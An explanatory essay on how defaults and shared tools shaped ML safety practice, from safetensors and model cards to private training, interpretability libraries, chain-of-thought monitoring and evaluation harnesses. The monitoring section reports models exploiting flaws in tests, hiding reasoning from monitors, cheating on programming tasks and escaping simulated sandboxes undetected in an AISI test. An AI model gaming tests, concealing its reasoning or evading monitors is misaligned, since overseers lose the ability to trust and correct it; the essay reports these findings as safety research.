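In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, an alternative format whose files contain nothing for the computer to run. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains that each file has a short header followed by raw numbers. For a table of 10 × 100 numbers at four bytes each, the header gives the table's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the next 4,000 bytes are the numbers.

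This makes safetensors less flexible than pickle. It can store a model's weights but not the code needed to use them, so users have to get that code elsewhere. For popular designs this is easy, because libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contain it.

### How safetensors became a default

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors software. The audit, published in May 2023, found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. It did find some missing checks and imprecise wording in the format's specification, which the developers fixed.

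The three organisations then set out to make safetensors the default in stages. Transformers already preferred a safetensors file if the user had installed the software to read it. The next step was to install that software with every copy of Transformers. The library would start saving models as safetensors only some months later, when most users could read the new files. If Hugging Face had changed the saving format first, people with older versions would have been unable to open new models, and many would probably have switched back to pickle. Transformers made safetensors its default for saving in November 2023.

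Changing the default format for saving models doesn't affect models that are already published, so Hugging Face built a tool to convert them. Anyone can give the tool the address of a public PyTorch model. It then makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click.

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, examined 43,596 of these requests. Owners had accepted 13.9%, left 83.5% open, and explicitly rejected fewer than 3%. They accepted 93% of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff. The overall acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

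Casey and colleagues suggest that many developers didn't trust the tool or didn't want to use it. Some had good reason to hesitate. In the 27 requests with at least two comments from people, the main concern was whether the converted file still worked, and a few developers reported files that crashed, failed to load or gave worse results. But inattention explains the open requests at least as well. Anyone could file a request for any public model, and many owners had probably stopped checking the page. If an owner did nothing, the model stayed in pickle, so the default worked against the safer format.

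The same researchers looked at the history of 1,032 model repositories (the folders in which people publish a model's files) that dated from before safetensors and had changed in 2024. They found 418 updates that added a safetensors file, of which 95.7% were accepted conversion requests. The other 18 files were added another way, most of them after November 2023, when the saving default changed. That timing is consistent with the new default having an effect, but 18 cases are too few to show much. The sample probably also exaggerates how many owners accepted conversions, because accepting one in 2024 counted as a change and so could qualify a repository for the study.

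Of the roughly 400 repositories that accepted a converted file, 394 also kept the pickle version. Owners may have wanted to avoid breaking other people's programs, but anyone whose software is set to load the pickle version still gets it.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's developers took an approach that didn't depend on model owners. In 2022 they added a restricted way of loading pickle files that lets a file call only functions on a short approved list. Users had to turn it on themselves until version 2.6, released in January 2025, made it the default. Anyone who installed that version got some protection from every old pickle file, including those whose owners had ignored a conversion request.

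However, the restrictions also block some harmless models, because they need functions that aren't on the list. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model would not load under the restrictions. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a single month, so the failures could inconvenience many users.

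A user who sees the resulting error can approve the missing function or turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of some libraries built on PyTorch had turned it off for all their users to keep older models working. Most of those users probably never knew that PyTorch had changed its default.

Restricted loading is also harder to secure than a format that holds no instructions. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in versions before 2.6 that could let a file run code despite the restrictions. People who had turned on the restrictions early were therefore less safe than they thought.

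In April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after PyTorch. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), two Hugging Face staff members called this a step towards using a safe format "everywhere by default". The move puts the format under the same organisation as PyTorch, the most widely used framework, which should make it easier for PyTorch to adopt safetensors. The format also no longer belongs to one company, so competitors have less reason to avoid it.

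### How many models still use pickle

Researchers have counted unsafe files in different ways, so their results look inconsistent at first. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted individual files and treated every format except safetensors as unsafe, including ONNX and NumPy files, which are much less of a concern than pickle. Kellas and colleagues counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whatever their age. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar popularity threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

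| Study | What it counted | Share with unsafe files |
|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* | 22,834 files in 4,023 repositories, 2024 | 59% of files (any format but safetensors) |
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 popular repositories, March 2025 | 44.9% had pickle files, and 21% had only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 popular repositories less than about a year old, 2026 | 9.3% had pickle files |

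The last two rows describe different groups of models, so they don't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a little over a year. They are consistent with a change in the saving default, which affects only new files. The types of model that people publish have also changed. Many newer language models come in GGUF, another format that stores data without code, so safetensors doesn't account for the whole difference between the rows.

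Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by their names, which can be misleading, but this probably made little difference. When Qin and colleagues checked 10,125 files whose names suggested pickle, only 580 were something else.

People keep using old models. Guo (2026) is studying 41 file formats using a sample of 10,000 Hugging Face models at each of 39 points in time. The samples contain 56,533 different models in total, so the average model appears in about seven of them. New models are a minority of what people download at any given moment, so a default that affects only new files takes years to reach most users.

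Download figures may greatly overstate how many people load pickle files. Kellas and colleagues reported that people downloaded repositories containing pickle files more than 2.1 billion times a month, and that the number was rising. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and Transformers picks the safer file when it finds both. The other 400 million or so monthly downloads are more worrying because those repositories had only pickle files. Qin and colleagues found that large organisations, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, had published popular pickle models within the past year, and that one such model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

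None of these studies measured how many attacks the new defaults prevented. Nearly all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face used pickle, so removing pickle should block the usual method of attack. But some models come with their own Python programs, which can be just as dangerous if a user agrees to run them. A safe file can also contain an unsafe model, because the format protects the computer that loads the weights but doesn't affect how the model behaves.

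### Whether speed made the difference

Safetensors files also load faster than pickle files. EleutherAI said they loaded about 100 times faster on a CPU, though it was promoting the format and that figure won't apply to every model or machine. A program can map the numbers from disk into memory without copying them first. It can also load only part of a model, which can greatly reduce the memory needed, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025). Someone who splits a large model across eight GPUs can have each GPU read only its share.

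At least some users cared more about loading speed than about security. In the discussions that Casey and colleagues collected, one developer wrote that the point of the format was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster in a popular image-generation program. Others worried about pickle, and one predicted that the industry would abandon it for security reasons. These are individual comments, and no study has separated the two motives. To do so, researchers would need something like a survey of people who switched, or an equally safe format that loaded no faster than pickle.

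PyTorch's restricted loading comes close to that second test. It doesn't make anything faster and sometimes stops a model from loading, yet it became the default in the most widely used framework. So a safety default doesn't always need another benefit. PyTorch's maintainers could impose it because they controlled the software, and most people noticed no difference. But the library maintainers who had to deal with the broken models got no benefit from the change, and some of them turned it off.

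An additional benefit probably matters most when someone has to do some work. Suppose a model's owner needs 30 minutes to check a converted file, which then saves each user 20 seconds per load. After 90 loads, the total time saved exceeds the time spent checking, and a model with 1,000 downloads a month would reach that point in about three days. But nearly all of the savings go to other people, so an owner who thinks only of their own time will ignore the request. Hugging Face had stronger reasons to do the work, because malware in the models it hosts would damage its reputation and faster loading makes its own libraries more attractive.

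Users don't seem to give the safer format much weight when they choose a model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the least downloaded 80%. Popular models were more likely to use safetensors, but the association barely met the threshold for a small effect, and it was weaker still when popularity was measured by likes. The switch to safetensors would probably have been much slower if developers had waited for users to demand it.

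### Which parts of model cards people leave empty

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to describe a model's uses, test results and limitations. On Hugging Face, the card is the text on a model's main page. A user deciding whether a model is suitable for, say, sorting job applications would look there for warnings.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for words that indicated particular sections. The table shows the share of cards with each section, both for all cards and for those of the 100 most downloaded models.

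| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most models on the site had no card, so only about 7% had a section on limitations. Only 30.1% of those sections discussed problems with the training data, and 27.2% discussed problems with the model itself. Of the sections on how to use a model, 8.1% mentioned uses to avoid.

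Most of the sections on environmental impact came from automated tools. Liang and colleagues found 639 such sections, and 542 contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, Hugging Face tools that train a model for the user and write part of its card. Without those tools, only 97 of the 32,111 cards (0.3%) would have had such a section. The tools could estimate a model's carbon emissions because they had run the training.

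Training sections probably benefited in the same way. Hugging Face's standard training program can write a card that lists the settings it used but puts "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week. The share with an environmental impact section was also rising, while the shares for all other sections were falling.

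Software can save a model's weights in a safer format because it already has the weights. Documenting a model's limitations is harder to automate because often nobody knows them. Someone has to think about who might use the model, test it on those people's problems, and publicly admit where it did badly. A documentation template can remind the author to do this but can't do it for them.

### Model cards since 2022

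Model cards have become more common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found them on 67% of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, with a median length of 238 words. They also traced how models descend from one another, as when someone takes a company's language model and trains it further on legal documents. Cards tended to get shorter along these chains and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This is a problem because further training can introduce new faults or remove safeguards, so a warning written for the original model may no longer be accurate.

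A count of model cards also includes templates that people uploaded without filling them in. One from May 2026, in a dataset on Hugging Face, still has the title "Model Card for Model ID" and the words "More Information Needed" where the developer's name should be.

Cards for better-documented models also cover technical details more than other topics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards from a range of models. More than 90% described the model's design, the measures used to test it and the computing power it needed. About 60% listed uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can understand the model's decisions. These rates are far higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the 100 cards were hand-picked, so they can't show that the average card has improved.

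### What happened when researchers added cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a good card attracts users. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the study's authors, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

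effect = change for models with new cards − change for the other models

The researchers added the model cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the other models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the other models did not change significantly.

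Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both batches, and a holiday should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, one or two that happened to become popular could account for much of the difference. If the comparison models in the second batch stayed level, the average effect across all 42 models was about 11%, which is a fairer summary than the 29% alone.

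Wu and colleagues found a similar association in a much larger sample. When they measured popularity by downloads, the cards of popular models had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for unpopular ones. Of the features they tried, card length was also the most useful for predicting popularity. This comparison can't show that longer cards attract users, because large companies can afford both good models and people to document them, and developers may improve a card after its model becomes popular.

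Even if better documentation increases downloads, downloads measure popularity rather than safety. A card with the warning "do not use this for medical diagnosis" works if a hospital reads it and chooses another model, which would lower the download count. A better experiment would add warnings to a random selection of cards and check whether people stopped using those models for the wrong purposes. That would be expensive, because Hugging Face can count downloads but can't see what people do with a model afterwards.

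Still, if model cards bring in users, developers have a selfish reason to write them, much as faster loading gave them a reason to adopt safetensors. But the sections that attract users aren't necessarily the ones that protect people. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had more code examples and links to papers, which help someone get started. A long list of faults might put users off.

### Letting AI write the card

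Roughly 613,000 models in the count by Laufer and colleagues have no model card. Writing the missing cards by hand, at 40 minutes each, would take about 409,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for some 200 people. Most of those models have few users and may not need a full card, but the size of the task explains why researchers have tried to automate it.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a system that gives a language model the files from a repository, along with any research paper about it, and asks it to write a model card. In a test on 48 models that already had good cards, 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the typical card among the rest had one section with an error. The system did worst on sections that needed interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations. Papers improved the cards more than any other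 source, and technical files such as the model's configuration made little difference.

This test was close to the easiest possible, since Toma and colleagues chose well-known models with cards of at least 1,000 words. A model with no card often has no paper either, so the AI would have only the files that helped least. Newer AI systems would probably make fewer mistakes, but a system would have to test the model, not just read its repository, to report a fault that nobody has looked for.

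Hugging Face could instead refuse to publish any model whose card has no section on limitations. Every new card would then have that section, but an author could just type "none known", and Hugging Face couldn't tell whether they had looked for limitations.

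## Safety methods that need access standard tools do not give

Some safety methods, unlike the switch to a safer file format, need information that standard tools discard, such as how much one patient's record changed a model during training or what a model computed halfway through an answer. For researchers who want that information, as for the inventors of capsule networks, progress depends on how well existing software supports their methods.

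### Training without exposing anyone's data

A language model trained on private documents may later repeat parts of them, including details such as Social Security numbers. Removing names from the data first is not a reliable fix, because people can often be identified from what remains. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed a stricter standard called differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result:

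P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a result that had a 1% chance without someone's record can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it.

The usual way to train a neural network to this standard is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a random batch of B examples, adds up their gradients and moves the weights w a small distance against the total. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds random noise to the total:

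ordinary training: new w = w − (η/B) × (g₁ + … + g_B)

DP-SGD: new w = w − (η/B) × (c₁ + … + c_B + noise), where cᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/length of gᵢ)

Here η sets the size of the step, and the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of σ × C. Suppose a model has two weights, C is 1, and a batch has three examples with gradients (3, 4), (0, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so DP-SGD shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two have length 0.5 and stay as they are. The total is now (0.3, 0.7) instead of (2.7, 3.9), and no one's record can shift it by more than 1. If the noise is (−0.4, 0.9), the model trains on (−0.1, 1.6), which moves the first weight in the wrong direction. In a batch of thousands, the gradients add up while the noise stays the same size, so private training needs large batches.

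The shortening has to happen before the gradients are added together, but frameworks were built to return only the total. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, one matrix multiplication gives the summed gradient for the whole batch without computing the separate gradients. With a million weights and a batch of 128, storing the separate gradients would also take memory for 128 million numbers instead of one million.

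*Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2020) reports that users had long been asking for separate gradients for each training example. In 2018 one of PyTorch's creators called this "currently impossible" with the framework's methods, and another estimated that supporting it would mean changing more than 5,000 lines of code. The obvious workaround was to process examples one at a time, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity. One group reported that private training took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. Another group's run went from 12 minutes to 14 hours.

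Facebook's Opacus library, released in 2020, attached extra code to PyTorch's layers to collect a separate gradient for each example in a batch, all at once. Facebook said this was about ten times faster than older libraries. Subramani and colleagues instead used JAX, whose vmap function turns a calculation written for one example into one that handles a batch in parallel. JAX's compiler then merges the steps into efficient code for the chip. The team also rebuilt parts of Google's TensorFlow Privacy library in a similar way. The table shows the time for one pass through the training data, in seconds.

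| Model | Ordinary training | Private, JAX or rebuilt TensorFlow | Private, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Image network (handwritten digits) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 6.50 |
| Image network (colour photographs) | 1.7 | 7.3 | 12 |
| LSTM (film reviews) | 3.6 | 8.2 | 407 |

PyTorch and TensorFlow normally run an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, with a large hand-tuned kernel from Nvidia. That kernel doesn't provide a separate gradient for each example, so private training couldn't use it. JAX built its LSTM from basic operators and could compile the private version almost as well as the ordinary one. Subramani and colleagues also measured how many examples fitted in memory at once, which for the LSTM was 9,943 with ordinary PyTorch and 10 with Opacus.

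This is a clearer example of the software lottery than capsule networks, because the time fell by a factor of up to 50 with the same method and chip. The advantage was also easy to miss, since a search before the paper came out found only two others that used JAX for differential privacy, and neither mentioned its speed. Google later added the paper's changes to TensorFlow Privacy, and other researchers used its findings to train a private version of BERT-Large. PyTorch has since added its own vmap. However, the largest model in these tests had about a million weights, and the timings are now several years old.

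Even with faster software, the noise still makes models less capable. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Subramani and colleagues left out very large models partly because they expected such models to learn almost nothing, which turned out to be too pessimistic. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it trained privately from scratch, with ε of at most 2. Google used very large batches to offset the noise, but judged the model to be roughly as capable as non-private models from five years earlier.

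VaultGemma's guarantee also protects each sequence of 1,024 word fragments rather than each person, so the model may still learn someone's address if it appears in many sequences. A company deciding today whether to train with differential privacy would worry less about a missing PyTorch function than about selling a model years behind its rivals.

### Looking inside a running model

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers. They record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and often change them to see what happens. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and then on the same sentence about the Colosseum. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation probably carries information about the landmark's location.

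Software for serving models to the public makes it awkward to inspect or change a model's internal computations. It is fast partly because it avoids writing intermediate results to memory. FlashAttention, for example, does not store the full table of attention scores, so a researcher cannot look up which words the model attended to. Serving programs also record a sequence of GPU operations, called kernels, and replay it without returning to Python, so code a researcher has inserted between two layers may never run. They process many users' requests together and split each layer across several GPUs, so a researcher may have to reassemble even an activation that was stored.

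Recording everything would also take a lot of storage. The larger Llama 3 model has 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers for every word fragment. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per fragment, or 1.3 terabytes for a million fragments. A company serving customers has no reason to store this data.

TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda started in 2022, takes the opposite approach. In its original design, the library contains its own version of each supported model, written for inspection rather than speed, and uses the same names for corresponding points in every model. A researcher can save all the activations with one line of code or attach a function that changes any of them. But someone has to write and check a new version for each new architecture.

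*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a library that works with a model's existing PyTorch code and a service for models too large for most laboratories to run. The user writes Python code that specifies which activations to read or change. NNsight records these instructions as a graph of operations and can send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service led from Northeastern University. NDIF carries out the instructions while running the model and returns only the results the user requested. Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model, but they can use only the models that NDIF hosts.

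Other tools help people to interpret the numbers once they have them. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder to separate them. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), rebuilt x = Df + a

loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ × (sum of the features)

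The last term penalises the network for using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training goes well, each feature responds to something a person can name, such as legal language or a particular city. OpenAI used an autoencoder of this kind to find its 16 million patterns in GPT-4.

Training these networks takes a lot of computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, mainly for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It said the work used about 15% as much computing power as training the 9B model and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Anyone can now download the autoencoders and study them with a single GPU.

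### Whether interpretability tools steered researchers

These tools probably affected which models people studied. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, became a standard research subject long after it had stopped being useful as a language model. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research used an early version of TransformerLens to trace how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Later researchers could start from that software and compare their results with what the Redwood team had found. Gemma Scope gave Gemma 2 a similar advantage, because a group that picked another model might have to train its own autoencoders.

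But researchers might well have chosen GPT-2 small even if no library had supported it, because it runs on a laptop, its weights are public, and a small network is easier to understand. The popularity of the models a tool supports also doesn't show whether the support or the popularity came first, since developers usually add models that people already want to study.

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, say that existing tools for managing activations are often tied to particular architectures or too restrictive for complicated programs. They put TransformerLens in the first group and NNsight in the second. This is their opinion of how the tools were designed, and they were introducing an alternative. They didn't measure whether the limitations changed anyone's choice of research topic.

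Their framework lets a user choose points in almost any model at which to record or replace activations, then converts the results to a common format. They used it to study systems that find objects in photographs, which tools written for language models do not handle well. They could examine how Grounding DINO, an open model, gradually identifies an object across its internal layers, but could only score the answers of Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash.

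It is also unclear whether tools made sparse autoencoders too popular. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was giving them lower priority, after finding that they were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, a much simpler method. A linear probe looks for a single direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. The team had built the largest public set of autoencoders less than a year earlier, so convenient tools did not prevent it from changing its priorities. Groups without the resources to test alternatives may find it harder to change theirs. The early results from Anthropic and others were also exciting enough to attract people even without convenient tools.

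Researchers could measure the effect of tool support by comparing pairs of open models with similar sizes, abilities and release dates. If TransformerLens added one model several months before the other, and the number of papers on the first model rose only after it was added, the library probably caused some of the increase. The case for steering safety practice through shared tools currently rests mostly on plausible stories and users' accounts of their tools.

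### Why models reason in text

Many recent language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers can access this text without any special library, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models often write things like "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in a test.

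Nobody designed the Transformer to provide this. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected agents to reason in long lists of numbers that people could not read, and says "we were lucky". The luck came from how information moves through a Transformer. It moves up from layer to layer but can't move back down, and at each layer attention can bring in information from earlier words. To do further work on a finished result, the model has to write a word fragment, which enters the bottom layer as new input.

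A model with 80 layers can take only about 80 steps in sequence before it writes a fragment of text, so longer reasoning has to pass through the text. If it writes 1,000 fragments, the limit rises to about 80,000 steps.

The recurrent networks that Transformers replaced don't have this limit, because their running summary could in principle carry a long chain of reasoning without any text. The Transformer's design suited the hardware and also made AI systems easier to oversee.

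Korbak and colleagues caution that this guarantee has limits. Hard problems force a model to write something, but the text need not be understandable to people. The model writes readable English mainly because it learned from human text. On easier problems, it may explain its reasoning only out of habit, which can change. Some harmful acts may also need little reasoning.

### How readable reasoning could disappear

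The most direct threat is a change of architecture. A model could feed its activations back into its lower layers without turning them into text, which would pass on far more information. Choosing one text fragment from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a list of 8,192 activations at 16 bits each holds up to 131,072 bits. A looped Transformer instead runs its information through the same layers several times before writing each fragment. Two passes through 80 layers allow 160 steps instead of 80, with no additional weights.

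In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used such a design in GPT-6 Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

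The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubted that loops were the cause. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he argued that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. This could explain why its reasoning is shorter, but an overseer has less to read whichever explanation is right.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far models can get without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary of the findings by the Chinese news site ifeng, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take up to about six minutes. A separate test on a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers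 had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

Pachocki's limit on depth, if correct, suggests that architecture isn't the whole explanation. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, and so does lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely fragments of text. Developers spend most of their training budgets on lowering perplexity. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. If the link holds, readable reasoning will become less necessary even if every company keeps the standard Transformer.

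Training can also make a model's written reasoning more misleading. Korbak and colleagues warn against rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, because it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. Rewarding answers that look good can have a similar but weaker effect, since the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. Companies also have a financial reason to reward short reasoning, because every token costs money to generate.

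AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out content they are told to omit, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

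Without the reasoning, monitors have to judge a model by its actions, and AISI's results suggest that this is a poor substitute. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them overall. Its safeguards were turned off for the test. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

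### Whether tools could help to keep it

Measurements are the easiest thing for shared tools to provide. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a prompt that anyone can give to a capable language model, which scores a piece of reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar recommendation in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026).

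In March 2026 OpenAI said it would report how well its models can control their reasoning text, and repeated a commitment not to train that text directly. Its report on its Astra model disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI released it anyway, but added monitoring to all external uses in which the model operates tools, at what it called a "significant compute cost". Publishing the measurement gave outsiders something to argue about and may have encouraged the extra monitoring, but it did not prevent the decline in monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers report on monitorability to the AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

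Training tools could do more. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. The model writes several pieces of reasoning for the same question, and the program calculates how likely each answer would be after each of them. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is:

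reward = log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability after all of them)

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three others. The average of the four is 0.3, and 0.9 is three times that, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer is equally likely whatever the model wrote, the reward is zero, because the reasoning had no effect on the answer. A second rule penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different answers from before, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

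Anwar and colleagues first trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, its score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The additional stage recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. In a harder test, they trained a small model to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the additional stage and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Lengthening the reasoning alone raised the catch rate to 3.9%.

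A popular training library could include this stage, or leave reasoning text out of every reward unless the user chose otherwise. That might prevent accidental damage by developers who add a length penalty without considering the monitor. But almost two-thirds of the cheating still went undetected, and the method has not yet been tested on a model like Astra, which can do far more without writing anything down.

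*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a separate model to translate unreadable reasoning into text. Checking the translation would require some independent knowledge of what the first model was thinking. Interpretability tools might provide that knowledge, but only to people with access to the model's activations. For the leading closed models, most of those people work for the developer.

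## Shared tools for testing models for safety

Most safety tests need a model's answers, not its activations. A tester sends the model prompts, collects the answers and scores them. Many teams have written their own programs for this, but small differences between them can make the results impossible to compare.

A shared evaluation tool stores the exact wording of each prompt, the model's settings, the scoring rule and a log of every reply. Another team can then run the same test on a different model, or read the log to check whether the score was fair.

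### How a prompt can change a score

EleutherAI maintains a widely used tool of this kind, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used it in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* to give several models the same science questions in two common formats. In one, the program shows the model a question and calculates how likely the model is to continue with the text of each possible answer. In the other, it also lists the answers as A, B, C and D and compares the probabilities the model gives the four letters. Random guessing would score about 25% in either format.

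| Model | Comparing answer texts | Comparing letters |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

Mistral-7B beats Falcon-7B by about 10 points in one format and 46 in the other. A company that tested its own model in one format and copied a rival's score from the other would mislead its readers, even though neither format is wrong. Biderman and colleagues believe the developers of the Mistral and Llama models used the letter format for this test without documenting it.

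The scoring rule can also change which answer counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model has to choose between a one-word answer with a probability of 10% and a four-word answer in which each word has a probability of 50%. The long answer's total probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so a program that compares totals picks the short answer, while a program that averages over the words picks the long one.

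Results can also change when the tool changes. Before version 0.4.0, the harness used its own format for MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Mistral-7B scores 48.3% in the harness's format and 58.6% in the test's original format. Researchers who use the harness therefore often state the version. The harness also prints a margin of error beside each score by default, so reporting uncertainty takes almost no extra work.

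### Attacks on image classifiers

The best historical test of whether a standard tool helps safety research comes from adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs altered to cause errors. In 2013 researchers found that changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Many papers then proposed defences.

A defence's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, attackers can usually change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Nobody can try every combination, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still gets right. The usual attack repeats one calculation, which pushes every value in the direction that increases the model's error:

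new image = old image + step size × sign of the gradient, cut back to the allowed limit

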